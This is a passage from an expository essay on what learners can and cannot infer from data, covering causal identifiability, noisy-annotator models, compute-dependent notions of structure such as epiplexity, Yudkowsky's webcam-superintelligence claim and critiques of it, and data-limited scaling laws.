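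Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are typical. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished three levels of questions, about what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every system of causes, knowing all the answers at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that if we drew a system at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. The step from seeing to acting has no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also explains. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computation or data from the lower level would change this.

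Data from experiments would help, because they contain information about actions. A randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the drug, would soon distinguish the two worlds above, but it wouldn't answer every question. Suppose half of the patients recover in both the group that gets a drug and the group that doesn't. The drug may affect nobody, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. If a patient took the drug and died, in the first case the patient would have died anyway, and in the second would have survived without it. No trial can settle which is true, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

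Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise, but the learner must add something to its observations, such as knowledge of which variables can affect which. Some methods assume that causes don't cancel exactly. In the second world in the table, they do. If 26% of patients were of kind A and 24% of kind B, the records would show that those who took the drug recovered slightly less often than the others. Because the records show no difference, a learner that assumed no exact cancellation would conclude that the drug does nothing. It would be right in the first world but wrong in the second, and it could never discover its mistake from the records.

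### What three independent annotators can recover

People who think the data can reveal more point out that real datasets often contain several reports of the same fact. If the reports come from annotators who make errors independently, a learner can work out how accurate each annotator is without being told any of the correct answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for this in 1979.

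Suppose three annotators label the same large set of items as +1 or −1. Half of the items are truly +1, and each annotator has the same accuracy on both kinds of item. If an annotator is right with probability a, the correlation between that annotator's labels and the truth is

c = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

An annotator with 90% accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and one who purely guesses has a correlation of zero. The learner can't observe this correlation directly, because it doesn't know the truth, but it can observe how often two annotators agree. If their errors are independent, the correlation between the two annotators is the product of their correlations with the truth.

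Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between the first and second annotators, 0.40 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third. Then

c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.40, c₂c₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8. It follows that c₂ is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and c₃ is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. The three annotators therefore have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%.

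Two annotators would not be enough, because a single correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. Even with three, the equations have a second solution, in which all the correlations with the truth are negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 25%. As with the opposite rule, the learner still has to assume something to exclude this solution. Assuming that the annotators are right more often than not is now enough to determine their accuracies.

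A learner that knows the accuracies can also estimate individual answers. When all three annotators agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 to 1. When the first annotator disagrees with the other two, the odds are 12 to 9 that the other two are right, a probability of 57%. The learner can identify likely errors, but some items remain uncertain however many items it sees. More independent annotators would reduce the uncertainty.

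This result holds well beyond the simple case. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022), Yang Liu, Hao Cheng and Kun Zhang found that three independent noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates, even if those rates differ from item to item. The labels must be informative, which rules out annotators who guess. If the third annotator guessed, two of the correlations above would be zero, and the learner could not work out the other two annotators' accuracies. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) proves a similar result for labellers that may narrow down the possible classes without choosing one, and shows that such exceptions are vanishingly rare among all possible combinations of accuracies.

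Nguyen and colleagues don't assume that the annotators are informative in this sense, so their requirement is stricter. They need at least 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes, which is three for two classes but 1,999 for a thousand. Since collecting that many would be too expensive, they generate extra labels from those of similar items. These help only if similar items tend to have similar labels, so the method replaces the missing data with another assumption.

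### An error that all three annotators share

The calculation also depends on the annotators making errors independently. Suppose all three copy from the same answer key, which is wrong on a random 10% of items, and each makes independent slips. If their copies match the key 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, the correlations between the annotators are again 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The learner will calculate the same accuracies as before, but these now measure agreement with the key. The annotators' true accuracies are 82%, 74% and 70%. For example, the first is right when the key is right and the copy matches it, or when the key is wrong and the copy doesn't match it, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

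The correlations would be the same if the key were wrong half the time and had nothing to do with the truth, so they put no limit on the size of the shared error. Adding annotators who use the same key would only make the learner more certain of what the key contains, including its mistakes. Krestnikov's altered Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every "France" became "Japan", contain a shared error of this kind.

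A fourth annotator who had never seen the key would not expose it, because that annotator's labels would look like less accurate copies of it. Two such annotators could expose it if they also worked independently of each other. Suppose their true accuracies are 90% and 80%, so the correlation between them is 0.48. Their correlations with the key are only 0.64 and 0.48, so if the key were the only thing the five annotators had in common, the correlation between the two newcomers would be 0.64 × 0.48, or about 0.31. From the higher figure, the learner could tell that the newcomers have something else in common, but not whether the truth is what the newcomers share or what the first three do.

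## The view that noise depends on the observer's computing power

Thinking longer doesn't help a learner find hidden causes or shared errors, because the data don't contain the missing information. Other data contain everything a learner needs, but extracting it takes too long. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues argue that unlimited compute is therefore the wrong idealisation. The same data can be structured for an observer with a lot of compute and random for one with little, so on their view the division of any dataset into signal and noise depends on the observer's compute.

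### Data that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. "Fast" means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length, such as its square or cube. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that no fast algorithm can predict the next bit of such a string noticeably better than by guessing.

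Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A learner that knows the generator and has unlimited compute can try all 2^128 seeds and discard those whose output doesn't match the data. After 150 bits, the chance that any wrong seed remains is about one in four million, so the learner can predict the rest with near certainty. The universal mixture M would succeed too, because the generator and its seed together make a short program. A fast learner would lose about one bit per symbol, a million bits in all, just as it would on real coin tosses. Even a computer testing a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

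The string is almost entirely signal for the first learner and entirely noise for the second. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, although modern cryptography relies on them. Their existence depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### A parity rule with some wrong labels

Cryptographers design generators to hide the seed, but a few random errors can also hide a simple rule. The standard example is learning parity with noise. It extends the odd-number rule to longer inputs, of which only some positions count. With 100 positions, the label for the input x is

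y = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + e (mod 2),

where each hidden bit s is 1 if its position counts, and e is 1 in a random 10% of cases, which flips the label. The inputs are random, and the learner has to find the 100 hidden bits.

A learner with unlimited compute can test all 2^100 possible rules. The right one disagrees with about 10% of the labels. Any other disagrees with about 50%, because two different parity rules give opposite labels on exactly half of all inputs. The learner can therefore look for the rule that disagrees with fewer than 30%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value. After m examples, the chance that a given rule falls on the wrong side of 30% is at most e^(−2m × 0.2²), or e^(−0.08m). By the union bound, the chance that this happens to any of the rules is at most the sum of their separate chances:

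2^100 × e^(−0.08m).

The learner's chance of failing is below 1% with 925 examples and at most about 1 in 40,000 with 1,000. No learner could reliably succeed with fewer than about 188 examples, because each label provides at most 0.531 bits of information about the rule.

A real computer could find a rule with 100 hidden bits, even though testing every possible rule would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion rules per second. If all the labels were right, each example would be a linear equation, and a computer could solve 100 such equations almost instantly. With some labels wrong, a learner can pick 100 of its 1,000 examples at random, solve the equations as if the labels were right, and check the answer against the other 900. Only about one choice in 70,000 avoids every wrong label, but a laptop could make enough attempts within minutes.

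With 1,000 hidden bits, an unlimited learner needs only about 8,700 examples, but the pick-and-solve method would need more than 10^45 attempts. A learner can't approach the answer gradually either, since a rule with 999 of the 1,000 bits right still disagrees with half of the correct labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related theorem that algorithms using only averages over the data need either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones to learn arbitrary parity rules.

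The fastest known general algorithm, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for n hidden bits. This is faster than testing every rule but slower than polynomial time. The formula leaves out a constant factor in the exponent, so it doesn't give an exact time for 1,000 bits. The algorithm adds examples together so that some of their positions cancel. Each round of additions also combines the errors, so an error rate of 10% rises to 18% after one round and about 30% after two. The algorithm therefore needs far more examples than the unlimited learner.

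*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls this running time the state of the art and reports a common belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) still cites the same algorithm as a known method for noisy parity, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a proof on the assumption that the problem is hard. Even if only a few positions count, say k of n, testing every possible set takes about n^k steps, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm substantially reduces the exponent.

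When we call data noise for every fast learner, we usually rely on a conjecture, and such conjectures can turn out to be false. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula with n variables can be true. The result doesn't give a polynomial-time algorithm and doesn't concern parity or pseudorandom generators. It may not help real machines either, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a similar algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

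### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues measure structure with the two-part code that divides data into a model and a remainder, but they limit the model's running time. Let X be a random variable that stands for a whole dataset. They consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any dataset, and also draw a random dataset from the same distribution, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

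|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over datasets. The two parts of this minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator looks like coin tosses by both measures. If the time limit T is polynomial, n bits of output have time-bounded entropy close to n and epiplexity close to a constant.

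The proof uses a good model as a test of randomness. Since probabilities add up to at most one, a model can give a probability of 2^(−(n−20)) or more to at most 2^(n−20) strings. That is about a millionth of all n-bit strings, so a random string rarely gets such a high probability. If the generator's output often did, the model could be used to distinguish it from random strings quickly, which the definition of a generator rules out.

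The generator is a short, fast program, but it is not yet a model in this sense because it only produces a string from a known seed. A model must also calculate the probability of a string without being given the seed, which requires finding out how many seeds produce that string.

The definition limits how long a model may run, but not how long it may take to find. In the example with 1,000 hidden bits, a program that already contains those bits is a little over 1,000 bits long and runs quickly. It saves 0.531 bits per label over guessing, so it gives a shorter total description once there are about 2,000 labels. The labels then have an epiplexity of roughly 1,000 bits, even though no known fast algorithm could find the rule. Finzi and colleagues use a similar construction, with a fixed secret key, to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as datasets grow. Their experiments come closer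 to measuring what a real learner can extract, because they include the compute for training as well as for running the model.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Searching through all programs would take too long, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Their simpler method measures the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from three bits per token to one over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. (A token is a unit of text, such as a word or character.) On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

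The area approximates the information that the network has absorbed. Suppose a sender and a receiver update identical networks after every token. The sender can then encode the data in a number of bits equal to the sum of the network's losses during training. If both had the final network from the start, the same data would take fewer bits. The difference is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the final network. This argument isn't rigorous, because both code lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible ones.

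The other method is more rigorous but two to ten times slower. A student network trains on data generated by a teacher network, and the estimate is the sum of how much their predictions differ at each step. The loss-curve method usually gives values several times higher, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

### Calculation can create information

Finzi and colleagues use these measures to explain three apparent paradoxes. The first is that, in classical information theory, a deterministic calculation can't create information. Applying a fixed function to data can't increase their entropy, and it can increase their Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program for the function, plus a constant. Yet AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, gained superhuman skill and tens of millions of learned parameters from little more than the rules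 and a short learning program.

For an observer with limited computing time, calculation can create information. A pseudorandom generator that turns k bits into n raises the time-bounded entropy by about n − k bits. The generator creates only noise, but other calculations create structure. Finzi and colleagues showed this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

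They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. For each rule, they trained networks of 30 different shapes and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of final rows. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row. The networks learned this quickly, and the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30, the loss did not improve, so the data had maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

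An ideal learner would find the three datasets equally easy. Each rule takes eight bits to specify and determines the final row exactly.

### The order of the data

The second paradox concerns the order of the data. An ideal learner needs the same total number of bits to predict X and then Y as to predict Y and then X, apart from small terms in the case of Kolmogorov complexity. For a learner with limited compute, the totals can differ greatly. For example, the product of two large primes is easy to predict if the text gives the primes first, but if the product comes first, the learner has to factor it to predict the primes.

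Finzi and colleagues proved that such differences must exist if there are one-way functions that map the set of n-bit strings one-to-one onto itself. In their experiments, transformers trained on eight steps of rule 30 reached the lowest possible loss when predicting later rows from earlier ones, but not when predicting earlier rows from later ones.

Another experiment trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of games from the chess site Lichess. One version of the data gave the moves and then the final position, which a program can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so a network had to infer how the players could have reached it. With enough compute, the version with the position first had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at low compute, where the networks probably learned only superficial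 patterns that both versions share.

The researchers then trained networks with 10 million parameters on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples each. On difficult chess puzzles, the two versions led to similar accuracy. When the task was to judge which side was ahead and by how much, the networks that had trained with the position first were significantly more accurate, even though they had the higher loss in the original training. A low loss therefore doesn't always indicate the more useful data. But the judging task also begins with a position, so familiarity with that format may explain part of the gain.

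### Text, images and transfer

Finzi and colleagues suggest that epiplexity could explain why training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does. They compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. The text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

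Structure was a small part of the total even for text. Finzi and colleagues also derived a formula for larger datasets from scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited compute, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, and about 2.7 trillion bits that stay unpredictable. This estimate is for very large versions of current networks, not for an ideal learner. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that much simpler programs might model the same data with far more compute, for example by simulating the laws of physics.

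Finzi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment on networks with 1.3 billion parameters, in which a method called Adaptive Data Optimization chose more data from sources where the loss was falling quickly. This gave better results than ordinary sampling on seven tasks and two other collections of text, and the chosen data had higher estimated epiplexity. The evidence is suggestive, but a method that favours a falling loss would be expected to raise estimated epiplexity, because the estimate is based on the area under the loss curve. They also say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, since the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to it.

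### Learning more than the source contains

The third paradox is that a learner trained to match the source's probabilities seems unable to learn anything the source doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues answer with Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A reader who can predict the murderer's name must have reasoned from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and made up the clues afterwards, without doing that reasoning.

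One experiment tested the idea by hiding up to five cells of a 32-cell row and training networks to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The networks eventually reached the minimum loss of one bit per hidden cell, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This fits a strategy of trying every combination of values for the hidden cells and discarding those that contradict the cells seen so far, which the program that generated the data doesn't need to do. The estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells.

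An easier experiment used sequences of eight symbols, each generated from a different random table giving the probability that one symbol follows another. When the networks saw only part of each table, they learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher in this case, which required both skills, than when the networks saw the whole table or none of it.

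### Gliders in the Game of Life

In mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A learner with unlimited compute only has to store these rules and apply them repeatedly to predict the grid thousands of steps ahead.

A learner without enough time for that has to find shortcuts, such as recognising gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, the learner can predict that a glider will move 1,000 cells diagonally in 4,000 steps, without simulating any of those steps. On a crowded grid, it must also know about blocks that stay still, patterns that oscillate, "guns" that produce gliders, and what happens when these objects collide. A program with all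 this knowledge is much longer than the rules, so the bounded learner may hold a richer model than the unbounded one.

Finzi and colleagues haven't proved this for the Game of Life, but they found a similar effect with 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps. At low compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they seemed to learn more of the patterns that move and collide under this rule. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule and had enough compute to apply it. Finzi and colleagues regard this as unusual, and expect that within realistic limits on compute, using more will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

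The richer model is longer, but it does not contain more knowledge in every sense. An unlimited learner could answer any question about where a glider will go by running the rules. It may not have a stored concept of a glider, because it can predict perfectly without one. Whether it understands the Game of Life less well depends on whether we count only what it has stored or also what it could work out.

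### Whether this changes the question

One objection is that anyone asking about an ideal learner has already assumed unlimited compute, so pointing out that a learner with less compute would see more noise does not answer them. As far as the theorems go, this is correct. Epiplexity does not weaken the proof that M learns every computable source, and for M the output of a pseudorandom generator is signal.

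Even on this view, the clerk's slips are noise for every learner if they are independent and follow no rule. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy can't add up to less than the entropy of the source, however much compute the observer has. Computing power matters only when apparent errors come from a calculation, or when random errors hide a rule, as in the parity example.

The view is still relevant despite this objection. If signal is whatever follows a rule that a learner could reuse, we have to specify which learner, and what counts as signal for an unlimited learner may be a poor guide to what counts for any real one. The rule 54 experiment suggests that a bounded learner's model isn't just an incomplete version of the ideal learner's. The direct networks were learning about moving patterns, while an ideal learner would need only the eight-bit rule. So a proof that an ideal learner would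 find a particular model doesn't show that a real learner gets closer to that model as its compute increases.

### Learning as a way to save time

A related argument is that an unlimited learner has less need to learn. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks where a program can check a proposed answer, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. With unlimited time, a solver could try every possible answer until one passed, without learning anything beforehand. Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants" and argue that the purpose of learning is to find answers sooner.

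The argument builds on a result by Levin and Solomonoff about a universal solver, which tries all possible methods and gives more time to those with shorter descriptions. If a method with an ℓ-bit description solves a problem in time t, the universal solver needs at most 2^ℓ × t. For a method that takes 40 bits to describe and one second to run, the limit is about 35,000 years. If experience with earlier problems shortens the description to 10 bits, for example because the method reuses familiar steps, the limit falls to 17 minutes.

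The time saved depends on what the earlier data D have in common with the solution h. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. In the example it is 30 bits, a speed-up of about a billion. They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, so data from a source with a 20-bit description can make a solver at most about a million times faster. They conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex, which seems to conflict with Occam's razor. But a simple source offers little speed-up because there is little to learn about it, and M would learn it with few errors.

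In both papers, what a learner needs to store follows from its limited time, and knowledge of gliders is a good example of a stored shortcut. But Achille and Soatto's argument that an unlimited solver needs no learning applies only when the solver can check its answers. Such a solver can factor a large number without past data, because it can multiply the factors to check them. It can't work out what the clerk will write for 27 + 45 without seeing the clerk's other answers, because the sum doesn't show whether the clerk carries. In the parity example, the learner needs the labelled examples to check a rule, and without them all 2^100 rules would remain equally likely even with unlimited time.

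## How much data a learner with unlimited compute would need

Even a learner with unlimited compute needs some data, but people disagree about how little would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the best-known claim in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third video frame of a falling apple. It might consider the theory less likely than Newtonian mechanics, but the theory would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

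In the story, Earth receives a message of about four million bits through the flickering of stars. After years of work, scientists narrow the explanations to two, one of which is that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second message supports that theory, and they begin to work out the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used data far less efficiently than is possible.

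Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A theory with a prior probability of 2^(−1,000) therefore typically needs at least 1,000 bits of data to become likely. But an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits, so this limit doesn't refute the claim.

### Considering a theory and having grounds to believe it

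Part of the claim is trivial for the universal mixture M. M includes every computable theory, so any computable version of general relativity has some weight before the first frame. "Under direct consideration" must mean more than that, presumably that the theory is one of a fairly small number of leading candidates.

A detailed reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal interprets the claim more strongly. In this interpretation, the superintelligence would assign a high probability to Newtonian gravity after three frames, and a fairly high one to general relativity after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky could have meant only that the superintelligence would invent the equations, but objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down. titotal cares about whether the frames provide knowledge that the superintelligence could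 use.

Yudkowsky claims less than this, since he allows that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. But the theory can rank among the leading candidates only if the learner's prior already favors it or the frames provide enough evidence for it.

### What three frames show

titotal agrees that a learner would get a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks at its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A learner could infer that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions.

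The third frame lets the learner estimate acceleration. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. But the learner can't tell from three frames whether the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. The fourth frame would be the first test of that, and titotal expects that later frames would soon add very little.

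The frames also don't show why the apple accelerates. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, objects might speed up naturally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, so it looks more complicated than these rivals. Two apples falling side by side even seem to be evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other.

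### Evidence per observation

We can turn this dispute into arithmetic. Suppose two theories predict the values a and b for a measurement, and the measurement's random error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the first theory is true, each measurement shifts the odds towards it by an average of

(a − b)² / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

The formula holds because the false theory's squared error is larger by (a − b)² on average. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is also the extra log loss from using the wrong theory.

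Suppose the true theory starts 100 bits behind, for example because its description is 100 bits longer. The number of independent measurements needed to bring the odds to even is then:

| Difference between predictions, as a share of the noise | Bits per measurement | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 139 |
| 1/10 | 0.0072 | 14,000 |
| 1/100 | 0.000072 | 1.4 million |
| 1/1,000 | 0.00000072 | 140 million |

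With one measurement per frame, 1.4 × 10^8 measurements would take 53 days of continuous video. Even a learner with unlimited compute would need that many measurements unless it had a more precise instrument. Because the evidence grows with the square of the difference, an instrument ten times as precise would need only a hundredth as many measurements.

A learner would need far more data to detect the attraction between two apples. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, gravity closes the gap by about 2.7 × 10^(−11) metres in the first second, less than the width of a hydrogen atom. (titotal's estimate of the acceleration is about ten times too low because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) A learner whose camera measured the gap to within a tenth of a millimetre would need about 2 × 10^15 one-second falls to overcome 100 bits, or some 60 million years of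 filming.

Even this assumes the errors are random. titotal points out that a gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than another apple's gravity pulls it, and that two apples side by side may change the airflow in a way that draws them together. That would be a consistent error, which more footage would not average out.

General relativity would be even harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. A learner estimating the strength of gravity from the same video would absorb most of that difference into its estimate. The evidence titotal cites for Einstein's theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and light that grazes the sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

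M's loss bound of K(μ) bits doesn't imply that it would discover the true theory quickly either. If Einstein's theory is true and its description is 100 bits longer than Newton's, a learner that keeps using Newton's loses almost nothing on each frame. It could continue for a very long time before its extra loss added up to 100 bits.

A learner that could design experiments would need far fewer observations. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance that he shielded from the wind. titotal concludes that such an experiment can't happen by accident and that no amount of intelligence can replace it.

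### How defenders answer

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that a frame contains much more than an apple's position. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, and the three colour channels carry some information about the light source. A learner might work out electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity, much as Einstein did. Studying light seems more promising than studying the fall. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and its noise would probably hide finer details.

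Another reply is that the laws of physics are short. If they fit into a kilobyte (8,000 bits), a few megabytes of images contain far more bits than a learner needs to specify them. But the learner also has to describe what connects the laws to the pixels, including the camera, the apple and the planet. And most of the bits in an image describe colours and random noise, which Newton's and Einstein's theories predict equally well. titotal compares this to photographing with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera reveals hardly more than a toy one.

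Some defenders doubt that Newton's theory is simpler than general relativity. The equations of general relativity are short for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved space, so the theory might rank high even without evidence that favours it over Newton's. titotal answers that a constant downward acceleration is simpler than either theory and fits the video just as well. Which theory ranks first depends on the prior, which for M depends on the choice of universal computer. A learner with a suitable prior could start with general relativity near the top of its list, but the three frames would then have contributed little to that ranking.

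*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, similarly describes inductive bias as built-in knowledge that has to come from somewhere. It also distinguishes between what follows from the data and what a learner can infer quickly. If a man says that the first of his three siblings is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. The essay's main argument, that a system must build up knowledge step by step and therefore slowly, applies to real systems and not to the ideal learner.

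titotal ends with a trick. The pictures of an apple and of grass in the post are computer graphics, and the software behind them includes neither theory of gravity. Defenders respond that somebody must have made the pictures, so a learner could ask which laws of physics allow people and computers to exist. Yudkowsky had a similar method in mind, which was to simulate all possible universes with simple physics and look for those in which an observer would receive the data. Nobody can do this calculation, so it is hard to rule out that it would favour general relativity, but nobody has shown that it would.

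Yudkowsky's claim is therefore defensible if it means only that general relativity would be one of the theories the learner considers. The apple's motion over three frames provides almost no evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory, and thinking more about the same motion wouldn't add any.

### Which losses compute can remove

Nobody can run an ideal learner on a video of an apple, but researchers have tested how much a language model can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful. They summarise such results with scaling laws, the simplest of which has the form

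L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E, the irreducible loss, represents the entropy of the text. Unlimited compute could remove the second term, which comes from the network's limited size, but not the third, which comes from limited data.

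Training a network on the same text repeatedly uses extra compute to partly make up for missing data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, but the gains from further passes shrink rapidly. Repetition also risks overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed law, with separate terms for overfitting and for the benefit of combining several networks. In this law, extra passes over the data reduce the loss from seeing too few tokens, and extra parameters reduce the loss from using too small a network, but both increase overfitting. Unlimited compute therefore doesn't reduce the loss to E if the data stay fixed.

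### Training on 200 million tokens without a compute limit

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train a language model with limited data but unlimited compute. They trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on text the networks had not seen. These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

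Standard training soon led to overfitting. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75. Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps pulling a network's parameters towards zero during training. They tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, and found that the largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as networks grew, following the curve

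L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already down to about 0.035. According to this curve, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43.

Combining smaller networks worked better. The researchers trained several networks of 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, then averaged their outputs. Such a group is called an ensemble, and an ensemble of three was already better than the limit for a single network. For larger ensembles, it helped to let each member overfit a little more, with more passes and less weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimated these limits from the same 200 million tokens:

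| Training recipe | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training (best result, not a limit) | 3.75 |
| One ever larger network, with tuned regularisation | 3.43 |
| Ever more networks of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more networks, each ever larger | 3.17 |

Standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. It would need 3.75 times as much data to match the best ensemble the researchers actually trained, which had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each.

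A small final model could keep most of the improvement. A single network of 300 million parameters, trained on the original data and text generated by an ensemble of eight networks, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of its size. A network could even learn from text generated by just one other network of the same size and outperform this teacher, reaching a loss of about 3.43. The generated text added no new information about the world, so the teacher must have left some of the information in the original text unused.

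Lower loss also led to better results on other tests. The best ensemble was about 9% better on average than the best standard network on three sets of questions about science and everyday physics. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an existing model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model that used 73 billion tokens.

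The fitted limits are less certain than these results. The curve for single networks has three adjustable constants but is fitted to only four network sizes, and the 3.17 figure comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves. When Kim and colleagues repeated the single-network fits with three random seeds, the limits varied by at most 0.02. Chance therefore had little effect on the fit, but the repeats don't test whether the curve keeps its shape for much larger networks.

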